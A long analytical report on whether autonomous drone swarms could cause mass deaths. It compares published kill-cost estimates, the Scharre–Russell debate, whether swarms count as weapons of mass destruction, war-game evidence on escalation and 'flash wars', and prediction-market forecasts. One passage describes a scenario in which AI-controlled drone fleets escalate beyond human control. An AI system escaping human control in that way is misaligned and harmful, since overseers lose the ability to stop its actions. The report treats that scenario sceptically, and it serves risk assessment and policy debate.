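In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Alexey Turchin, who studies risks of human extinction, estimates what it would take to kill everybody with drones. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and takes $30 as the price of a small camera drone. If every drone killed one person, the drones alone would cost $300 billion, and delivery would cost even more. He considers $300 billion out of reach even for a superpower. He thinks a superpower would pay at most $100 billion, or $10 a drone. He expects mass production to bring the price down further, to about $1.30,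 because he estimates that a thousandfold rise in output cuts unit costs sevenfold. But he starts from the price of a toy, and a weapon that must find people by itself needs better parts.

Turchin names several conditions for a global catastrophe. Drones would have to cost less than $10, perhaps less than $1, and fly much farther than small drones can now. Defences would have to lag behind. Governments would have to build huge stocks of drones that can kill civilians, probably during an arms race or a world war. Superintelligent AI would have to arrive late, or it would become the greater danger first. He puts the chance that drones alone cause human extinction at about 1% but doesn't derive the number or give a date. He thinks it much more likely that they would add to the deaths in a world war.

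In *Drones* (2026), the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi starts from production instead. He estimates that factories make about 10 million lethal drones a year and that output doubles roughly every ten months. He writes that on this trend drones will outnumber people in eight years. The arithmetic is correct, since 10 million has to double fewer than ten times to reach 8 billion. If the trend continued to 2100, annual output would be a 34-digit number, so the growth has to stop, and when it stops matters far more than the current rate.

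Bardi expects limits too. He thinks the AI industry may outbid drone makers for chips and minerals. He also compares drones with smartphones, whose makers took about 16 years to get from their first million to a billion, doubling every 19 months. At that pace, drone output would need more than 15 years, rather than eight, to reach 8 billion. Phone makers sell to most of humanity but produce only about 1.4 billion phones a year.

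Bardi adds that a billion single-use drones a year, at under $1,000 each, could kill everyone within "a few decades". If "a few decades" means 30 years, about 27% of the drones would each have to kill one person. He wrote the essay with considerable help from two chatbots, and his production estimate is a round number, so any result based on it is rough.

| Calculation | Drones | Price of each | Share that kill someone | Deaths | Cost per death |
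|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* | Not given | Not given | Not given | Half a city | $50 in a city of a million |
| Walsh, low | 10,000 | Not given | 10% | 1,000 | $1,000 if a drone costs $100 |
| Walsh, high | 10,000 | Not given | 50% | 5,000 | $200 if a drone costs $100 |
| Aguirre | 200,000 | $100, plus $100 for delivery | 50% | 100,000 | $400 |
| Turchin | 10 billion | $30 | 100% | 10 billion | $30 |
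| Bardi | 1 billion a year for 30 years | $1,000 | 27% | 8 billion | About $3,750 |

None of these authors measured the share of drones that kill someone. They chose it, or in Bardi's case left it implicit.

### Scharre's objections and the reply

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film effective propaganda but a poor argument in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published a month after the film's release. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he rejects: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. He said they range from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

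Scharre accepted that the technology exists, that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and that nobody could prevent it. But he doubted that anyone would build, deliver and successfully use them in the numbers that the film's scenario requires.

Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues replied in January 2018. Their central claim, as given in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), was that a few people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of autonomous weapons because nobody has to supervise each one. The four called this an inescapable consequence of autonomy. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) had already argued that these weapons matter more for being scalable than for beating soldiers in combat. Unlike rifles, which each need a soldier, autonomous drones don't each need a pilot. According to Turchin's summary, the four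 also argued that states have reasons to build large drone forces, that defence is difficult and that terrorists could get hold of the weapons.

Autonomous drones don't need pilots, but people still have to build, store, maintain, transport and launch them, so the claim that an army could use unlimited numbers goes too far. An army that can launch 10,000 drones with a hundred people has a frightening weapon, but it can still attack only with the drones it has in stock and can transport.

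Events since 2018 have supported Russell's side on mass production. The four writers cited the Switchblade as a lethal small drone already in mass production. It was a weak example, because it was still expensive and scarce in Ukraine four years later. By September 2025, though, Russia was reportedly launching thousands of Molniya drones. But armies buy such drones to fight other armies, and Scharre doubted that governments would build them for mass killing.

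Aguirre thinks attackers would have a motive to use drones because they would leave a city's buildings standing and its land habitable. Drones could also pick out people by uniform, ethnic group or identity, which he thinks would ease the qualms that discourage leaders from using nuclear weapons. A sceptic replied, in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, that three years after the film nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were not so easy to make or so useful. Russia has probably used such drones in Zaporizhzhia since then, which weakens this objection, but there were only a handful and they were looking for propane tanks rather than hunting thousands of people.

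Scharre noted that the US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam and catch small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Bardi objects that good defences are so expensive that governments will protect bases and leaders but not ordinary people. Turchin also thinks only a small group could have high-quality protection, and only briefly. Both are probably right about the first hours of a surprise attack, but over months people find cheap protection and learn when to stay indoors.

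The little evidence on armed groups supports Scharre. In January 2018 rebels attacked Russian bases in Syria with home-made drones. Kallenborn counts 13 drones in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) but ten in a shorter article for the Modern War Institute, and Turchin counts 31. Russia said it had stopped them all without injuries. The group that claimed the attack said it had destroyed a missile launcher worth about $400 million, but nobody has confirmed this. The attack was a crude early attempt on a defended base, so it is weak evidence about what an attack on a crowd would do.

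### Drones per death in real wars

War deaths provide a rough check on the share of drones that kill someone. Bardi's figure of 10 million lethal drones is for production in 2026. His growth rate implies that factories made about 4.4 million in 2025, or between 21 and 49 for each of that year's 90,000 to 210,000 drone deaths. If they instead made 10 million in 2025, the range is 48 to 111 drones per death. The full range of 21 to 111 implies that roughly 1 to 5% of drones kill someone.

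Ukrainian figures give a similar result without Bardi's estimate. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in October 2024 that Ukraine could build four million drones a year. Ukraine's defence ministry claims about 30,000 Russian casualties a month, which works out to 11 drones per casualty. If 26 to 67% of those casualties die, the range in the estimates above, Ukraine uses 17 to 43 drones per death. The true number is higher if output has grown since 2024, and lower if Ukraine did not build or use as many drones as it could.

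Turchin assumes one drone per death, Aguirre two, and Walsh two to ten. Replacing their assumptions with the wartime range of 21 to 111 drones per death changes the results greatly.

| Calculation | Original result | Result at 21 to 111 drones per death |
|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots*, $25 million | Half a city | 750 to 4,000 deaths, at $300 a drone |
| Walsh, 10,000 drones | 1,000 to 5,000 deaths | 90 to 480 deaths |
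| Aguirre, $40 million | 100,000 deaths | 1,800 to 9,500 deaths, at his own prices |
| Turchin, 10 billion people | $300 billion | $6 trillion to $33 trillion, at $30 a drone |

The wartime range may understate how many people each drone could kill in an attack on unprepared civilians. Factory output includes drones that crews use for training, keep in storage or fly at vehicles and buildings. Most of the people under attack are soldiers with trenches, nets and jammers. A crowd in a market or a mosque has none of these, and one strike can kill dozens, as in Sudan. A surprise attack on a city could kill far more than one person per 21 drones, at least at first.

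Other evidence suggests that 50% is too high even against civilians. Of the civilians hit by short-range drones in Ukraine in 2025, only about 15% died. Some drones injured several people, and a different weapon might be deadlier. But if half of Aguirre's drones hit one person each and 15% of those people died, his estimate of $400 per death would rise to about $2,700. Human pilots also chose the victims in Ukraine, and software may be worse at choosing them.

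Deaths do not rise in proportion to the number of drones. If Bardi's doubling time is right, world drone output roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of October. The number of Russians whom Ukraine claimed to kill or wound with drones each month did not double over that period. Some of the new drones went to Russia or into storage, and Russian soldiers probably learned to avoid some attacks. Multiplying the new output by the old number of casualties per drone would have forecast about twice as many casualties as Ukraine claimed.

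Strategic bombing also killed far fewer people than the bombs could have. By Bardi's totals, the Allies dropped between 1.3 and 2.7 million tons of bombs on Germany and killed between a third and half a million civilians, which is less than half a death per ton, though elsewhere in the essay he gives 0.8 deaths per ton. A ton of bombs could kill dozens of people in an open square, but the people of German cities were mostly in shelters or somewhere else.

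#### The cost of a death in Ukraine

At $300 a drone and 21 to 111 drones per death, the drones cost between $6,300 and $33,000 per death. This excludes crews, radios and the reconnaissance drones that find the targets.

A much lower figure of about $1,000 per death in Ukraine is unverified because it has no first-hand source. It would pay for only three $300 drones per death. A skilled unit might achieve that if it counted only the drones it flew at people and left out its other costs. A unit that reported everyone it hit as killed would also get too low a figure. But three drones per death would account for only 300,000 to 700,000 of the millions of drones produced in 2025, so the average cost per death across the whole drone war is very unlikely to be as low as $1,000.

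### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drones and terrorism, makes the fullest case for classing some drone swarms with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He would include only armed, fully autonomous swarms, and he uses "swarm" only for drones that communicate with each other and change their behaviour in response.

Treaties prohibit states from placing weapons of mass destruction on the seabed or in outer space but do not define the term, so they would cover any drone swarm classed as one. This classification may also affect whether countries go to war. In a 2012 American poll that Kallenborn cites, 17% of respondents supported military involvement in Syria, but 63% supported it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

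A study by Seth Carus found 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" in use within the US government, some listing types of weapon and others describing effects. A UN definition from 1946 includes future weapons whose destructive effect is comparable to that of atomic, chemical or biological ones. Kallenborn thinks this is too loose, because an assassin can use a toxin such as ricin to kill one person, which makes a handgun comparable. He therefore asks why people separate these weapons from others, and finds three reasons: how much harm they do, whether they can spare civilians, and how they kill.

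Armed autonomous swarms fail the third test because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives rather than disease, poison or radiation. He argues that they pass the first because an attacker can add drones until the swarm is able to kill more people than any threshold a definition might set. In the Modern War Institute article, he points to Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and writes that the larger group could certainly cause mass casualties if the drones carried bombs.

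This is the weaker half of Kallenborn's case. Display drones fly where nobody is trying to stop them, and a show choreographed in advance isn't a swarm by his definition. An army can also add more rifles or artillery shells without turning them into weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn writes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction, and would deter an enemy less reliably than nuclear weapons because there are so many defences against swarms.

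Aguirre's definition separates drones from rifles better. Under it, a weapon of mass destruction lets one person directly cause many deaths without an army or a similar organisation. By Kallenborn's figure, chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. Drones probably killed at least that many in 2025, but this took a great many pilots and crews, and few people would call a piloted quadcopter a weapon of mass destruction. The comparison with chemical weapons would be much stronger if one officer could order the same number of deaths in a day.

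Russell takes a similar view in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, where he considers it self-evident that a weapon is one of mass destruction if someone can kill a million people with it by typing a command. At 21 to 111 drones per death, killing a million people would take 21 to 111 million drones, or two to eleven years of world output at the current rate Bardi gives. At Aguirre's two drones per death, it would take 2 million, or less than three months' output. The disagreement about whether such a weapon is near therefore depends on the share of drones that kill someone, which nobody has measured for this kind of attack.

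Russell and Kallenborn also give opposite reasons for the same label. Kallenborn argues that autonomous swarms are indiscriminate because software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians and is unlikely to do so soon. Russell calls the weapons selective and warns that a swarm could kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic or religious group. Both can be right, because software might sort people by visible traits, with many mistakes, and still be unable to judge whether someone is a lawful target. The tests of aerial recognition support Kallenborn's claim more clearly than Russell's.

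Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist at the University of Surrey, accepts that one could make a case for banning small autonomous weapons that target people. But in the university's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, he doubts that they are on a par with weapons of mass destruction and notes that people can abuse any weapon.

Any definition of weapons of mass destruction based on effects is hard to apply to drones, because ten drones could be an ordinary weapon and 100,000 of the same model a weapon of mass destruction. Russell warns that a war could therefore grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without anyone crossing a recognisable line, whereas the first use of a nuclear weapon is unmistakable. Kallenborn suggests in the Modern War Institute article that 10,000 drones attacking civilians might justify outside military intervention,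 while two drones attacking a base in an existing war probably would not. He thinks governments will probably never agree on an exact threshold between the two.

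## Evidence on whether autonomous weapons make war more likely

Calculations about drone swarms assume that someone has already decided to attack, but autonomous weapons could also change how readily leaders make that decision. They could affect how often wars start, how far those wars escalate, and how many people die in a war of a given size. Some of these effects may well increase deaths while others reduce them.

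Suppose ten wars start in a decade. Each has a 95% chance of staying small and killing 10,000 people, and a 5% chance of growing into a war that kills a million. On average, the ten wars would kill 595,000 people in total.

| Change | Average deaths in the decade |
|---|---|
| None | 595,000 |
| Wars that stay small kill half as many people | 547,500 |
| The chance of escalation rises from 5% to 6% | 694,000 |
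| Twelve wars start instead of ten | 714,000 |

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, though real wars also vary enormously in size. Raising the risk of escalation by one percentage point causes about twice as many deaths as making small wars safer prevents. Escalation may therefore have the largest effect on the total, but the evidence on it is also the weakest.

### The political cost of attacking

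Leaders who invade another country expect to lose soldiers, and expect voters or generals to turn against the war if too many die. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that autonomous weapons weaken this restraint. In a war against a much weaker country, the attacker loses machines instead of people and meets less opposition at home. Leaders of equally strong countries become more willing to start small clashes with each other, which can then escalate. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has made a similar argument in interviews.

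Simmons-Edler and colleagues generously assume that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers would, so their argument doesn't depend on the weapons making mistakes. In their view, better software makes war more likely because it lets an attacker replace more soldiers. They also expect countries that can't kill an invader's soldiers to turn to terrorism and assassination as a deterrent.

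Some evidence suggests that leaders use force more readily when they risk only machines. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, though sending a drone on a mission is a much smaller decision than starting a war. But the paper also cites work suggesting that the public cares more about a war's aims and chances of success than about casualties.

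The argument also applies more strongly to governments that voters can remove. Russia has kept attacking Ukraine despite having more than 400,000 soldiers killed or wounded in a year, by Ukraine's count. Robots would give a government that can bear such losses little more political freedom to go to war, though they might give it the troops it needs to start a second one.

Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* lists recent wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine in which armed drones played a dominant and perhaps decisive part. It argues that cheap drones make conflict between states tempting. But a weapon can dominate a war without having caused it. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with crewed tanks and aircraft, and small attack drones came to dominate the fighting later.

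### Machines that replace soldiers or deter attack

The most direct counter-argument is that machines may be destroyed where soldiers would have died. Suppose an invasion would kill 10,000 of the attacker's soldiers, 10,000 of the defender's and 5,000 civilians. If the attacker replaced enough soldiers with machines that only 1,000 of its soldiers died, and nothing else changed, total deaths would fall from 25,000 to 16,000. The number of such invasions would have to rise by 56% to bring total deaths back to the original level. So even if losing machines is politically easier than losing soldiers, total deaths would rise only if this made leaders much more willing to invade, or if some wars escalated.

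In Ukraine, however, drones have replaced some of the artillery that used to kill soldiers, but mostly not the soldiers themselves, who still hold the trenches. Machines can save many lives only if they also take over the jobs in which soldiers die, such as holding ground and carrying supplies. If only one side can do this, it saves only its own soldiers and may be able to fight for longer.

Cheap drones can also strengthen a weak defender, which should discourage invasion. Ukraine, for example, has used explosive motorboats against a much larger Russian fleet. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) describes a war game on whether long-range autonomous underwater vehicles could help the United States deter or counter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The vehicles showed promise for surveillance before a war, dealing with mines and attacking in swarms at chokepoints, but were vulnerable in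 the shallow Taiwan Strait. *Aquatic Tiger* concludes that they would be useful only if the United States deployed many of them and planned well ahead, and even then would not be decisive. The game tested how well the vehicles would fight, so it provides little evidence on whether they would deter Chinese leaders from invading.

Drones could also make civil wars more common and longer, according to an essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Would-be rebels need enough manpower and firepower to fight a government, which drones could help provide, and if they can hold out, the government is less likely to win quickly. In Sudan, both the army and its paramilitary opponents have drones, which fits the argument, but nobody can know how long the war would have lasted without them.

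Drones may also let a country get its way without fighting. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that countries with armed drones can make cheap but credible threats against opponents that have none. If the opponent gives in, the dispute ends without deaths. But the low cost that makes a threat believable also makes it easier to carry out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues start their argument from the same low cost.

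### War games about aircraft that an enemy shoots down

Lin-Greenberg tested what happens after a country loses a drone. He recruited 28 people with military experience, divided them at random into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a neighbouring American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

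All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended striking Katunia, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. They joked about the loss, and one player summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator". The crewed-aircraft teams talked about deterring further attacks and recovering the bodies, even though a recovery mission would mean sending troops into Katunia.

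If three of the seven teams had been inclined to choose strikes whatever Katunia shot down, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance of all three being in the crewed group. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but seven games are too few to give a reliable rate. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot survived. They seem to have considered a crewed aircraft more important in itself, whether or not its pilot died.

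Real incidents partly support the games' results. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Donald Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if the aircraft had had a crew.

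But leaders have also shown more restraint after losing a crew than the players did. In 1962 a Soviet missile brought down an American aircraft over Cuba and killed the pilot, and President John F. Kennedy chose not to order strikes. In 1969 North Korea killed 31 Americans aboard a reconnaissance plane, and the United States mobilised forces but didn't bomb North Korea. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that players may take more risks than real decision-makers because a game has low stakes. His players were also military planners, while elected leaders made the final decisions in 1962 and 1969.

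#### More incidents with milder responses

Milder responses to lost drones don't necessarily mean fewer wars, because countries may use drones more often. A 2018 study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, summarised by ExecutiveGov, warned that governments would send drones where they would not send pilots and that their opponents would be more willing to shoot. Lin-Greenberg found support for the second point in another war game. He also agrees with the first. In *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an MIT Security Studies Program article about his later book, he says that states are more willing to use drones in disputes but less likely to retaliate when they lose one.

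Suppose a country flies 100 crewed missions near a rival's border, loses two aircraft and retaliates with a strike after one of the losses. If it flew 300 drone missions instead and lost 4% of the drones, it would lose 12. Drones would lead to fewer strikes only if the country retaliated after fewer than one loss in 12. Four games without a strike are too few to show that the rate is that low, because even if one loss in 12 led to a strike, four games would produce no strikes about 70% of the time.

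### Escalation between machines

In Lin-Greenberg's games, people had half an hour to argue about the risk of war. The fear about autonomous weapons is that two automated forces could fight several rounds before anyone discussed that risk. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls this a "flash war", a common term that compares it to the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. No authority can suspend a fight between two countries the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

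Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed uncrewed boats. Both governments have programmed their boats to return fire and to attack whatever launched the attack.

1. One navy's boat misreads a sharp turn by a rival boat as an attack, and fires.
2. The rival's boats return fire and also hit the crewed ship that launched the first boat, killing sailors.
3. The first navy's system treats the sailors' deaths as grounds for a wider response and attacks a coastal radar that was guiding the rival's boats.
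4. The radar also helps to warn the rival's leaders of a nuclear attack, so they fear that one has begun.
5. Leaders on both sides now learn of attacks on their own people or territory, but don't know that the first shot was a mistake.

Each rule may have looked reasonable to the officers who approved it, because they considered it separately from the other side's rules. Step 4 is based on a concern raised by the defence researcher Burgess Laird in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He imagines NATO using swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to push back a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. Russia relies on some of the same networks to operate its nuclear forces, so its leaders might think NATO was trying to disarm them and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still could.

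If the machines in the strait took ten seconds to respond, they could exchange 30 attacks in the five minutes an officer might need to reach a minister, which could leave people too little time to intervene. Whether the fight grew would depend on the machines' programmed rules, not on speed alone. If each attack were 20% larger than the last, the attacks would be about six times their original size after ten rounds. If each were 20% smaller, they would shrink to about a tenth of that size.

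Physical limits also slow the process. Software can choose a target in a fraction of a second, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres. Boats close to one another could fight several rounds before anyone noticed, while attacks on distant bases would leave leaders a little time to react. The first fight would end when the boats ran out of ammunition, unless a person or an automated system sent more.

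People can escalate a crisis merely because they fear fast machines. Laird argues that a government facing a sudden automated attack may strike first to avoid responding with a badly weakened force. In her chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Garcia (2026) similarly warns that AI systems that advise commanders could speed up a crisis until leaders of nuclear-armed states authorise attacks before they understand what is happening.

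Automated forces may also make wars harder to end. Laird suggests that if one side slows its attacks to show that it wants to negotiate, a machine programmed to exploit every opening may attack harder. CNAS (2021) warns that combat too fast for people to control could also prolong a war. A programmer could tell the machine to pause when the enemy pauses, but an enemy who discovered the rule could use the pause to reload.

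#### The most extreme scenario

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how such a process might kill nearly everyone. Rival countries guard their borders with fleets of tens of millions of drones controlled almost entirely by AI. When one side crosses a red line, the other's fleet attacks automatically and crosses a red line in turn, until the fighting becomes a global war. The scenario requires governments to build these fleets, give up control of them and fail to regain it. It also requires the drones to keep finding people to kill. The paper shows how these steps could combine but gives no reason to think they are likely.

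Maas, Matteucci and Cooke doubt that drone swarms will cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because of limits on production and cost. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They consider the connection between military AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous. If autonomous drones started a nuclear war, the strict, broad and all-drone counts would not include the people killed by nuclear missiles.

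### A war game with autonomous forces

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, ran a war game in which players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show the other side their determination. A government that gives its weapons more autonomy for this reason also leaves itself less time to correct an error.

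The game suggested that crewed forces might deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. An attacker would risk killing soldiers stationed on an ally's territory and provoking their government. Destroying a few robots might not provoke anyone, as Lin-Greenberg's players showed. RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. These findings could both be true, because an ally may trust a commitment that an enemy still wants to test.

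RAND calls its report exploratory, and one game can't show how often machines would cause escalation. The designers of such a game also have to decide how its machines behave, and if they assume the machines respond quickly and forcefully, escalation may follow largely from that assumption. The result does show that experts found the process plausible and that human players did not prevent it.

RAND and Lin-Greenberg reach different conclusions because they studied different parts of a crisis. Lin-Greenberg's players decided how to respond to the loss of one machine and faced no live opponent, while RAND's players dealt with machines that could act before people responded. Both results could hold in the same crisis if officers decided not to escalate over a lost drone, but their automated defences had already fired back.

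Nobody has documented unintended escalation between opposing autonomous weapons in a real war. The 2003 Patriot accidents showed that an automated system can help to start a mistaken attack, but the victims were on the same side and didn't shoot back. Russia and Ukraine now use partly autonomous drones against each other, but they were already fighting a full-scale war when those drones arrived, so we can't learn from their war whether such drones could start one.

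Leaders may also avoid the danger by keeping the weapons out of tense situations. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the United States unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation. But some accidents can happen without anyone deciding to attack. Tom Shugart, a former submarine commander who ran a CNAS war game on encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft, told Breaking Defense that current agreements either don't cover these craft or require precautions they can't take, such as keeping a lookout on duty. CNAS (2024) treats incidents between uncrewed systems as a possible route to war between the United States and China.

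### Studies of armed drones and conflict

In 2016 the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded that drones were unlikely to have much effect on wars between countries, according to Disanto (2016). They thought drones might even make disputed borders safer by letting each side see what the other was doing. They based their conclusion mainly on the technical limits of drones at the time, so the war in Ukraine has made their forecast about how drones would affect the fighting out of date, but it has not shown whether drones make such wars more likely to start.

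Researchers have better statistics on terrorism. Earlier research focused on American strikes in Pakistan, but *Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive* covers eighteen countries with armed drones. Its main estimate, according to a summary from the MIT Center for International Studies, is that a country that obtains armed drones has about six fewer terrorist attacks a year (a 35% fall) and 31 fewer deaths from terrorism (a 75% fall). The estimates change with the statistical model, so the researchers are more confident that terrorism falls than about how much.

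The figure of 31 lives saved leaves out the people whom the drones kill, so it is not a net saving. By the American government's own count, its strikes outside declared war zones killed about 350 to 385 people a year from 2009 to 2015. The comparison shows that total deaths can rise while attacks fall, but not that drones increase deaths on balance, because the United States is only one country and an unusually heavy user of drones.

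Wars between countries are too rare for this kind of study to detect a modest effect. Suppose one starts every two years on average. Researchers would need about 200 years of records to distinguish a 20% increase in that rate from chance, though about eight years would be enough if autonomous weapons doubled it. A decade with few new wars could therefore rule out a very large effect, but not a smaller one that would still kill hundreds of thousands of people by 2100.

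### From piloted drones to autonomous ones

Most of this evidence concerns remotely piloted drones, though some of it probably applies to autonomous ones. Officers in Lin-Greenberg's war games accepted the loss of a Predator because nobody was aboard and the aircraft was old and replaceable. A cheap autonomous drone would also be uncrewed and replaceable. One officer said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft might justify sending in special forces, so losing a drone that carries secret targeting software could provoke a stronger response. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated losses to make a country less restrained, and a swarm could lose hundreds of drones in an afternoon.

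The evidence doesn't cover drones that kill people, because the players in the games were deciding how to respond to the loss of an unarmed aircraft. If an autonomous drone mistakenly sank a patrol boat, the boat's government would be in the position of the three teams that had lost a crew, all of which chose military strikes. It would also have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

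## Forecasts by prediction platforms and expert panels

Forecasters can use the evidence on how wars start to estimate how likely autonomous drones are to kill a given number of people, though the evidence alone can't establish that probability. No platform or panel appears to have published a forecast of drone deaths by 2100. Existing drone forecasts cover narrower questions, mostly over the next decade or so, and the questions still open have fewer than 60 forecasters each.

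Most of these forecasts come from two websites, Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus users enter a probability or a date, and the site publishes a community forecast, which is roughly the middle answer. It scores users on accuracy once the outcome is known. Manifold users bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. Ordinary users write many of the questions on both sites, so definitions vary widely.

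### Killings outside war

The forecast closest to a death toll is for Wombat's Metaculus question *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035?*, named after the short film. In late 2024, 53 forecasters gave a median of 68%. The mean was 62.7%, because some of them thought the event much less likely than the rest did. By October 2025 the median was 80% among 59 forecasters, according to the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). The most recent published value is the 75% that Founders Pledge gave in 2026. With so few forecasters, a few new or revised forecasts can move the median by several points, so these changes don't show that the danger grew and then shrank.

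The forecast probably refers to something like the strict count. If piloted drones counted as slaughterbots, those of Haiti's security forces might already have killed enough people to reach the threshold. No drone that selects its own targets is documented to have killed anyone outside a war. The title also doesn't specify whether the 50 people must die in one attack. If deaths from separate attacks count, several gangs that each killed a few people a year could reach 50 by 2035 without any attack that made international news.

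A 75% chance of at least 50 deaths implies an average of at least 37.5 deaths by 2035. That is only a minimum, because the forecast would be the same whether forecasters expected 50 deaths or 50,000. If the risk were the same every year, a 75% chance over eight and a half years would mean about 15% a year. Drones would then be practically certain to cause at least 50 deaths by 2100, but the calculation doesn't show how many more they would cause.

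### Killings in war

Manifold's *Will autonomous drone swarms kill over a thousand soldiers* covers deaths until the war in Ukraine ends. The probability was 42% in September 2025, with about 16 traders, up from 23% a year earlier, with about 13. The creator defines a swarm as five or more drones that act together and work autonomously, though people may give them instructions. The drones must also fly with rotors, which seems to exclude Russia's winged V2U, although its reported group attack in May 2025 is one of the closest known cases to what the market describes.

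The creator will cancel the market if credible estimates at the end of the war fall on both sides of 1,000. That could easily happen, because armies don't publish how many people their drones kill without human approval. Traders normally get their stakes back from a cancelled market, so the 42% is closer to the chance of a "yes" if the evidence settles the question than to the chance that swarms will kill 1,000 soldiers.

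An older question had a much better definition but a standard of proof that was almost impossible to meet. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) asked about lethal force against a human target and used the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon. It required a statement from someone with authority to speak on the matter. The crowd put the chance at 0% in the scoring period that ended on 24 December 2021, but even if correct, that forecast would have shown only that nobody expected an admission. An administrator later voided the question.

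### When armed forces will field the weapons

In May 2025 Metaculus users began to forecast when a G-20 country would field lethal military weapons that use AI and need no human approval (Metaculus, *When will a G-20 country field fully-autonomous...*, 2025). The 17 forecasters gave a median of May 2031. They put a 25% chance on a date before late April 2029, 25% on one after July 2037, and 7.4% on one after January 2050. By October 2025 the median had moved only a month, to April 2031.

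On a literal reading, the United States fielded such a weapon, the Phalanx, long ago, and Russia has probably fielded one too, the V2U. The median forecast of 2031 suggests that many forecasters thought the question required something more, perhaps a weapon that hunts people or an official announcement. If the seventeen forecasters had different ideas of what would count, they may not have been forecasting the same event.

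*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts by Metaculus's "Pro Forecasters", who are recruited from the most accurate 2% of its users. They forecast when the United States and China would each field an uncrewed naval vehicle with offensive weapons, outside tests and exercises. Remotely operated vehicles counted, so the forecasts are not specific to autonomous drones.

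| Country | 25% chance by | Median | Chance of a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2024 | September 2025 | 25% after November 2027 |
| China | October 2024 | May 2026 | 29% after January 2028 |

The forecasters didn't think technology would be the main obstacle, because since 2005 Israel had operated a boat that could carry a remote-controlled gun. They expected China to be slightly later because its military had been slower to develop and integrate new technology. Some suspected that both countries had already fielded such vehicles without any public report.

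The same group put the chance of an air or sea incident between American and Chinese forces before 2028 at 19%. They thought growing use of drones would lower this risk, because shooting one down causes no military casualties and so would not meet the question's criteria. This partly agrees with Lin-Greenberg's war games, in which players responded mildly to losing a drone. But part of the reduction comes from the question's wording, which excludes drone shootdowns without casualties, however often they happen.

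### AI catastrophe and rogue AI

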